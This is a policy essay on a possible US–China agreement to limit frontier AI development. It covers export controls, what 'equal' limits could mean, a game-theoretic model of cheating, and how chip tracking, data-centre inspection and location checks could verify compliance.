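A president can undo a unilateral restriction quickly. Trump opened H200 sales to China with a single announcement and needed no consent from Beijing. Washington could reverse that decision just as easily, so China had little reason to rely on it. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases and exclude some of the chips from subsidy programmes. According to a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the requirement that H200s pass through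 the United States for testing increased Chinese fears that someone would tamper with them.

Negotiated agreements also end. Astral Codex Ten cites two nuclear precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian arsenals for decades, but the two countries fell out over Ukraine, and the last treaty lapsed in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years after it took effect. But a government that leaves an agreement also releases its rival from its commitments, a drawback it does not face when it drops its own export control.

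When a Chinese company buys smuggled chips today, BIS can punish the seller or blacklist the buyer, but the Chinese government has broken no promise. Under an agreement between the two countries, a secret shipment to a Chinese state project would put the Chinese government itself in breach, and the United States could resume whatever it had given up. This penalty is heavier but also more dangerous, because it could restart the race.

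American restrictions and limits agreed with China have nearly opposite effects on Chinese chipmaking. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American restrictions raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, and that Chinese companies responded with better software and models that need less compute. No American rule can limit the chips SMIC makes for Huawei, but an agreement could, because Beijing would be a party to it. Plan A includes Chinese factories for this reason.

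A restriction that offers nothing in return also gives the other side little reason to comply. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, borrows three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, it must be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. China has no equal substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so a modest demand might succeed. But the controls in effect require China to stay behind in a technology its leaders consider vital, and the essay argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up such an interest.

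### The argument for equal terms

People who want an international pause in AI development often argue for equal terms roughly as follows:

1. China will not agree to a permanently inferior position in AI.
2. The United States will not agree to one either.
3. A ceiling on dangerous AI can last only if China consents to it.
4. So a lasting ceiling has to be the same for both countries.

China's official statements support the claim that it will not accept inferiority. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) demands "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, whatever its size or form of government. It opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain and calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". At the United Nations in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation,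 equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to the ministry (2025).

Diplomats say such things about many subjects, so it matters that people closer to China's security services hold similar views. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an essay from a think tank with close ties to China's national security authorities. The essay's list of AI risks includes cyberattacks and models nobody can explain, but also China developing AI more slowly than other countries. Concordia AI concludes that some Chinese security experts want international cooperation on safety while pursuing technological parity with the United States.

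History is another reason for equal limits. China's constitution and schoolbooks describe a century in which stronger powers exploited a technologically backward country, and the Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on having ended that exploitation. Any Chinese leader would find it hard to defend a treaty that kept China behind.

China does tolerate being behind in practice. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag in compute and models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry and concentrates on applying AI. But a country that is trying to catch up has not agreed to stay behind. States have also sometimes signed unequal limits. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States and Britain in 1922, but left the treaty system in the 1930s. An unequal AI agreement might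 therefore be possible for a few years, so the word "permanently" in the premise is important.

The official texts are weaker evidence that China would accept an equal ceiling, because Beijing could invoke a right to develop AI against any cap. Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown include objections to unequal limits and objections to any limit at all. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, attacked the inequality, pointing out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation and restrictions on China at the same time. Ma Jihua, another telecoms expert, made a similar objection in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". An equal limit would address both men's objections.

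Equal limits would not meet the objections of Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). China's foreign ministry takes a middle position. In September its spokesman called for stronger safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", but said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Equality therefore looks necessary for Chinese consent, but it may not be enough.

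Whether a ceiling needs China's consent depends on how long it has to last. Washington can slow China by withholding chips, but two studies suggest that it can't hold China below a fixed level of capability for many years. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can bring enough chips together for one leading developer, and that it already has enough to match the scale of leading American training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute past improvements in AI methods took to develop. Many took so little that the paper considers compute caps alone "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and it reaches the same conclusion about export controls. As methods improve, China could reach a given capability with chips it can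 make itself. Someone who expects the decisive period to be over in two years can accept these findings and still prefer to withhold chips.

American officials make the same argument in reverse. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted by the Center for American Progress (2026). The think tank wants Washington to test China's willingness anyway. Bessent's reason counts against the United States stopping alone, but it would no longer apply if China stopped too.

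Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because one side could accept a lower ceiling in return for compensation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States, with about 80% of the world's AI chips, slows down and China checks that it is doing so. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Most of the burdens would fall on the United States, the stronger side. The argument for a common ceiling must therefore also assume that neither government would trade its standing for money or access, which seems more plausible for a permanent limit than for a short one.

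Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China because it offers access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. How serious this problem is depends on what "equal" means.

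### Four meanings of "equal"

AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has nine to twelve times as much compute as China. Suppose for simplicity that the United States has 10 million chips and China has 1 million, each equivalent to an H100. An equal rule could mean at least four things.

| Equal rule | American chips | Chinese chips | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
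| Same freeze on present stocks | 10 million | 1 million | Growth | Growth, and any chance to catch up |
| Same total ceiling, for example 5 million | 5 million | Up to 5 million | Half its chips | Growth beyond five times its present stock |
| Same limit per training run | 10 million and growing | 1 million and growing | Its largest runs | Its largest runs |
| Same duties, open access to chips | 10 million and growing | 1 million plus whatever it buys | The power to deny China chips, and secrecy | Secrecy |

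**An identical freeze** stops both countries from adding chips. If each would otherwise have tripled its stock within a year, the United States gives up 20 million chips and China only 2 million. But China's share stays at one eleventh for as long as the freeze lasts, so the rule is equal only in form. This version best fits American interests, but unless the freeze is short, it is also the version that the argument about consent most clearly rules out.

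A limit on additions would be less one-sided. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that Washington and Beijing negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres can be built. If each country added the equivalent of 1 million chips a year, after five years the United States would have gone from 10 million to 15 million and China from 1 million to 6 million. The ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5 without either country scrapping anything. To add that many, China would have to make or buy slightly more chips each year than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

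**The same total ceiling** for both countries would have very different effects depending on its level. With a ceiling of 1 million chips, the United States would have to give up 9 million and China none. With a ceiling of 10 million, the United States would only have to stop adding to its stock, while China could in theory expand its own tenfold. At Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, that would take China about ten years. China would probably see a ceiling it couldn't reach for a decade as another freeze, unless the United States also sold it chips.

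With a ceiling of 5 million, the United States could sell 4 million of its surplus chips to China and would have to scrap only 1 million. Both countries would immediately have the same compute. Most people who object that the United States would surrender its lead have this version in mind, and they are right about it. American companies would lose half the capacity they use to serve customers and train models, and a Chinese rival would receive most of it. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to this without a severe scare.

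Another objection to a total ceiling is one that NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, makes to AI arms control in general. It says that counting and capping AI like a class of weapons is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over industrial inputs. Unlike warheads, which have no civilian use, most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, so a cap on all chips would restrict online shopping and drug research along with dangerous training runs.

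**The same limit per training run.** A narrower rule, which applies the same limit to each training run, avoids much of this drawback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the same training thresholds for every party and cites the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Plan A's ceiling on capability is similar because it restricts what each country may build rather than how many chips it may own.

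Suppose the limit is 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of the run for Grok 4. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, each chip contributes 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days:

- All 10 million American chips together could do a run of 3.1×10^28 FLOP, 62 times the limit.
- All 1 million Chinese chips could do 3.1×10^27 FLOP, about six times the limit.

Nobody would use a country's whole stock of chips for one training run, but the comparison shows that the United States gives up more in the size of its largest possible run. Both countries keep all their chips, and China's best-equipped developer could train a model as large as any American one. That is close to the equality CSIS considers decisive.

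The United States could still do 62 such runs at the same time, and China six. The United States could also use far more compute for experiments, inference and reinforcement learning, unless the limit counted those too. The study of algorithmic innovation suggests that developers would keep finding better methods under the limit, so both governments would have to lower it over time to hold capability steady. Beijing might complain that a country with ten times the compute would find more of those methods, while Washington might complain that a Chinese developer would reach the same ceiling without having paid for a comparable lead. A rule that both sides have some reason to resent may be easier to agree on than one that clearly favours either.

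Under equal terms, developers in the United States and China would submit to the same tests and inspections, and those that complied could buy any chips they could afford. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows a similar principle. The United States would keep its existing advantage at first, but lose the right to preserve it by refusing to sell chips.

How fast China caught up would then depend on how much it could spend and how many chips Nvidia could produce. CFR, an American think tank that opposes sales, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. In the example, those chips would raise China's stock from 1 million to 4 million and cut the American advantage from tenfold to 2.5-fold. CFR means its estimate as a warning, but it is also a measure of how much Washington has to offer in a negotiation.

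Unlike equal stocks, open access would leave China dependent on American companies and their suppliers for chips, and a later US president could stop the sales. Beijing would therefore probably keep building its own chip factories as insurance, however generous the terms.

These versions can be combined. For example, both countries could accept a limit per run and the same inspections, while American chip sales rise in steps as each inspection succeeds. The United States would then never have to hand over everything at once.

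### The American lead and the risk of cheating

Critics say that the United States would lose its lead under any equal agreement, and that China would cheat. NIPP combines these worries, arguing that China would gain a net advantage if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines both worries with a mathematical model. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan chose the values that governments are assumed to place on each outcome, but the model shows which kinds of equality have large downsides.

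The weaker country, the "follower", advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term stands for what the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that this closes each month. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A country that pauses alone can therefore stay ahead only for a while. If both pause, the lead stays the same. The objection about surrendering a lead thus applies much more to a lone pause, and to versions of equality that transfer chips, than to a joint pause.

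After both sides pause, one might secretly resume. Gan values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and the open race that follows if the other side finds out in time at 1.0. If cheating succeeds with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*), which is less than the 2.5 from cooperating when *p* is below about 68%. On these values, inspectors can deter cheating if they have more than about a 32% chance of finding the secret project before it succeeds.

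If *m* is the monthly rate at which monitoring would find such a project, and *w* is the number of months before it succeeds, then the monitoring needed is:

*m* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be 0.032. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and *m* rises to 0.087, about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the example, neither government would pay for more than 0.056, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months. An agreement between countries with equal compute therefore could not begin on these terms. It could if monitoring cost half as much, because a window of about 3.5 months would then be enough.

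Equal terms face a serious difficulty because the versions China is most likely to accept bring the two countries closer together in compute, which makes cheating faster and harder to deter. Freezing each country's stock of compute would preserve the gap but offer China the least. A common ceiling at a high level of compute therefore depends on cheap and reliable monitoring even more than a freeze does.

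The window also shrinks over time if companies keep installing chips during a pause. In Gan's main example, it falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, and the agreement becomes too expensive to police after about 19 months. The model implies that adding a freeze on chips to a pause in training would stop this decline, because growth in compute causes it. Plan A's five-year pause would probably need such a freeze or much cheaper monitoring.

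By Gan's calculation, a government gains nothing on average by cheating when inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding a secret project in time. But a government that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three. If a secret advance could lead to a catastrophe, both sides would want a much higher chance of detection.

American critics usually worry about Chinese cheating, but China would have at least as much reason to worry about American cheating. A secret run the size of Grok 4's takes about 161,000 chips for 90 days, which is 16% of China's stock in the example and 1.6% of America's. If inspectors could account for 95% of each country's chips, the 50,000 missing in China would be too few for such a run, but the 500,000 missing in the United States would be more than enough. To be equally certain about both countries, inspectors would therefore have to account for a larger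 share of American chips than of Chinese ones.

### Two different systems of government

Identical rules could also work differently in the two countries because their governments have different powers over companies. China's state can give a developer orders in private, and the developer's employees may find it dangerous to report a secret project. American developers face courts, journalists and staff who resign in public. The same inspection would so give Beijing more assurance about the United States than it would give Washington about China. Negotiators could respond by making data centre inspections more intrusive in both countries, since intrusive inspections depend less on what employees are willing to say.

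But Washington would have trouble keeping its side of the bargain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that help govern frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release, let alone of working with China to reduce risks. Beijing's ministries have similarly confused and overlapping responsibilities. American developers' current promises are voluntary, and a president who agreed on a limit with Xi would probably need Congress to bind them to it.

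China Focus takes a more hopeful view because there are few companies to control. It estimates that the two countries together have perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier, few enough that governments could summon the head of each one. The trade disputes of the late 2010s, by comparison, involved some 50,000 exporters. The essay predicts that this will change as Chinese companies sell more AI abroad and open-weight models spread, so it calls for rules soon.

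The two countries would also need a way to settle disagreements. In one episode of Plan A, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators have no objection, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this is not a procedure for resolving disputes. Under Plan A, each country could disable the other's data centres but would lose its own as a result, so a failed negotiation could wreck both economies. The critique argues that either government would be unlikely to sign without knowing how they would resolve disputes before resorting to a shutdown.

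One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. A rule that the ceiling rises only when both governments agree would help, because a dispute would then leave it where it was. But the rule would give each government a veto over the other's progress, which is a large concession for the country that is ahead. It would also do little to settle disputes, like the one in the scenario, over whether the existing ceiling already covers a new method.

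The critique also questions whether China would see any need for a deal. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. China may therefore not believe that it is about to lose. The author replied that the side falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, so if China did catch up, the United States would be more eager for one. This is sensible, but an agreement requires both governments to want it at the same time. That seems most likely when neither is sure who would win, or when both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

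### Who makes the first concession

Some supporters of equal terms want Washington to relax its chip controls before talks begin, to build trust. They also argue that the controls make it harder to win domestic support for an equal agreement, because the more the controls succeed, the larger the lead the United States would have to give up. They point out that the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

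The obvious objection, in line with Anthropic's argument about leverage, is that Washington would give up what it could trade for a deal before getting one. People who think an agreement is unlikely have another reason to keep the controls, because a US lead would still be useful if the talks failed.

Washington could propose equal terms without easing its export controls first. It could offer China an agreement and openly tie the controls to China's answer, as it ties sanctions on Russia to the war in Ukraine. China would then know how to end the controls, and Washington would keep its leverage until it got something in return. Under the present controls, no Chinese promise about AI safety would lift them. Trump opened H200 sales without asking for any limit on Chinese AI, so Washington has already given away part of what it could have offered.

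This order would not satisfy everyone who wants to ease controls early. If the controls make Chinese leaders too suspicious to negotiate, an offer tied to those controls may look like an ultimatum. The United States could test this without giving up much by offering a fixed number of H200s in exchange for one verifiable action, such as joint testing of a frontier model from each country, and stopping there if China refused.

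### Countries outside the agreement

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so they could adopt limits before other countries join, but their agreement would affect everyone who buys chips or uses models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how an American rule, the 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports, already affected Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia and other countries that had based their AI plans on access to more compute. CSIS warned that such countries might turn to alternative technologies led by China.

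An agreement between Washington and Beijing would take away that alternative. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that developing countries already depend on a handful of foreign companies and must accept the rules that come with their products. Xiao is criticising American policy, but the criticism would apply just as well to two governments that ran the chip supply together.

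Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much in AI. That underrates the Netherlands, South Korea and above all Taiwan, without which nobody could control the supply of new chips. These three would need a real say from the start. Countries that only buy chips have less bargaining power. A fixed share of compute or a vote on later changes to the ceiling would protect them better than a promise of benefits.

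China's 2023 AI governance initiative demands equal rules for all countries, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. A private deal with the United States would give China the parity it seeks, but the developing countries it claims to speak for could accuse it of joining the kind of exclusive group it opposes.

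## Whether limits on both countries could be verified

Neither the United States nor China would keep to equal limits for long without good evidence that the other was doing the same. The most complete plan for getting that evidence is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI, an American nonprofit, expects human extinction if anyone uses methods like today's to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Its draft is stricter than most proposals, so it requires more verification.

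### What the draft agreement requires

The draft limits the total compute of each training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban on training starts at one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Even DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much as the draft allows. Companies could keep running the models they already have. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

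The member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move them all into monitored data centres. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) would be banned anywhere else. At the speed and utilisation assumed in earlier sections, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so a banned training run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. The limit on further training would be easier to break, since the same chips could reach its threshold of 10^23 FLOP in six months. The drafters call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

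Members would also restrict research into better training methods. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto the decisions of its technical body. The council would also approve short-notice "challenge inspections" by consensus, which, taken literally, would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Each would therefore rely heavily on its own satellites and intelligence services, as both are expected to do under the draft.

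If a state broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Such threats might work on a small country, but the United States and China are both nuclear powers, so the realistic penalty for either is that the other resumes its own development.

### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

New chips are the easiest part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and asked at what scale each kind of check would stop working. They think inspectors could already follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored site, because so few plants can make them. Members of the agreement would halt production at any plant they couldn't track. Factories for frontier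 chips are too large and complex to keep secret for now.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 kinds of check by how close they are to use. It rates a registry that tracks each AI chip from the factory until its destruction as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no basic research. The registry would have to include the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, which inspectors could count only with Beijing's consent.

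Chips that companies already own are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and it could identify which companies own 15.7 million of them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Working from this estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

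A million chips is about six times what the illustrative training run, the size of Grok 4's, would need. Most of them are probably doing ordinary work for companies that no one has catalogued, but a suspicious government couldn't assume so. Governments would have better information than Epoch AI, such as sales records and compulsory declarations. The drafters don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

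### Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors may know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the chips in its estimate, although it looked only for large sites. Satellite images reveal these sites mainly through their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all the smaller ones.

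Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. How much this matters depends on the limit inspectors have to enforce. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility and the same assumptions about speed as before.

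| Undeclared site (H100-equivalents) | Can satellites find it? | Time to do 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit | Time to do 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 4 weeks | 40 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 400 years |

A limit near the present frontier would thus be fairly easy to police, because any site that could break it within a year would be large. The draft's limit is far harder to police, since a site that satellites would probably miss could break it in a month. But a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would give the cheat no advantage unless it also had much better methods, because companies have already trained models with hundreds of times as much compute. Because the limit is so low, inspectors could miss small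 breaches and still have time to catch a serious one.

Deliberate concealment makes verification less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can be fully confident that there are no hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The builders, engineers and suppliers that a hidden site needs can also reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews require no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are.

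### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once chips are in a monitored site, inspectors have to establish that nobody is using them for a banned run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, describes six "layers" of verification.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | The other side may not trust the chip's maker |
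| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, which analysts compare with the declared work | Analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may stay loyal |
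| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues believe each layer, once fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence by itself, and that using several together would protect against the failure of any one. But they expect cheaters could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed soon would depend mostly on people, including inspectors inside the data centres.

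Sensors would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which inspectors check that an operator's declared jobs add up to roughly the computation its chips performed. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and inspectors estimate from their power use over 90 days that the chips did 3.1×10^25 FLOP. If the declared jobs come to only 2.5×10^25, then 6×10^24 FLOP is unexplained. The method depends on an accurate estimate, however. An error of 10% would be about 3×10^24 FLOP, which is three times the limit for a whole training run in MIRI's draft but less than a hundredth of a run like Grok 4's. Inspectors could therefore use accounting to verify a limit set at the frontier long before they could use it to verify MIRI's.

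Inspectors would also need to check that declared jobs are what the operator says they are. In one approach, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at intervals and records the data used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at the end. They can also sample chips. If 1% of a site's chips had done undeclared work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. It is difficult to prove that nobody could fake the records, and Ansari lists this method among those that still need research.

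Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable today, according to Ansari. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers have tested this only with cooperative operators. Some AI chips, including the H100, have a secure area that can be used to verify what software is running on them. The versions Ansari reviewed can't yet do this for jobs spread across many chips, which include every frontier training run.

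A meter built into each chip to count its operations would be much more precise. One published design would spread 10,000 small security circuits over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would equal about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to put the meters in every chip.

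Governments can sign an agreement before these meters are ready. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off under the draft, and inspectors check that they stay off. This is reliable but expensive, because chips that are off can't serve customers. Better technology would mainly let more chips keep running, with fewer inspectors watching them.

### Protecting secrets during inspection

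A data centre may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and sometimes military work, and an inspector who could read all of this could also steal it. The drafters admit that verification could leak sensitive information. A developer would have good reason to resist inspection if its main competitors were in the inspectors' country.

Inspectors can check some things without seeing a developer's secrets. When the developer saves a copy of its weights, it can give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from them. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if the developer altered them later. To repeat part of a training run, the two sides would use a small neutral cluster that they guard together. The developer loads the weights and data, the cluster repeats the calculation, and inspectors learn only whether the results match. Baker and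 colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to be done.

Verification works best for limits on the amount of compute, which inspectors can check with meters, hashes and a few repeated calculations. The draft also restricts training methods. To confirm that a run uses only approved techniques, a person, or software that both sides trust, has to examine the training code, which is among the most valuable things a developer has. The two governments could protect more secrets by limiting only the size of runs, but developers could then keep improving their methods.

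Baker and colleagues would also leave small users alone, since they designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of clusters as small as 17 chips, including those at many universities and companies that have never trained a frontier model. Its drafters accept that some of these powers could serve an authoritarian government, but think that a private race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of the same kind.

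### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip or server that report on or limit where it is or what it does. Location checks are closer to use than most of these mechanisms. In a location check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

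Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, close to a landmark in Singapore. A reply within two milliseconds shows that a chip is within 200 km of Singapore. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one.

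Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Existing H100s could take part after a software update, since they already have the secure area needed to protect the key. Elaborate equipment might fool the system, but Ansari considers this a theoretical concern so far.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require something of this kind for exported chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. The department could choose a location check or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that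 audits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the operator can prepare for them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but Foster's account fits the low cost estimates.

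The Act is now part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills. A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. It would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

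Tracking under the Act would help BIS enforce export controls, but would do little to verify a treaty. The tracking covers chips that leave the United States, while China would mostly want to check the much larger number that stay there. A location check also doesn't show what a chip is doing.

### Whether both sides could trust the same feature

China has already reacted to American proposals for tracking chips. On 31 July 2025, a few weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain, with supporting documents, whether the H20 had "backdoors", which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a chip or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating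 chips and shutting them down remotely.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers could exploit them too. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise the concern, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the concern was reasonable, because the Chip Security Act was already before Congress and a Chinese buyer cannot easily inspect the inside of an Nvidia chip.

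Beijing still objects to the American measures. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add three of them to the defence bill, calling the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

Under a treaty, each government would distrust the other's chips. Washington would be unlikely to accept a Huawei chip's reports on itself if Huawei had designed the reporting feature. Export controls can rely on a feature that one side imposes, because only the seller has to believe the results. An agreement between equals needs results that both governments believe, and neither will trust a device that only the other has been able to examine.

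If the two countries jointly designed the security parts of the chip and published the design, experts on both sides could look for hidden functions. The countries would then have to confirm that factories had followed the design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the circuits of finished chips and comparing them with the plans, although researchers still have to develop a reliable way to do this. Each government could pick the chips to test at random, which would make it risky to tamper with even a small share of them.

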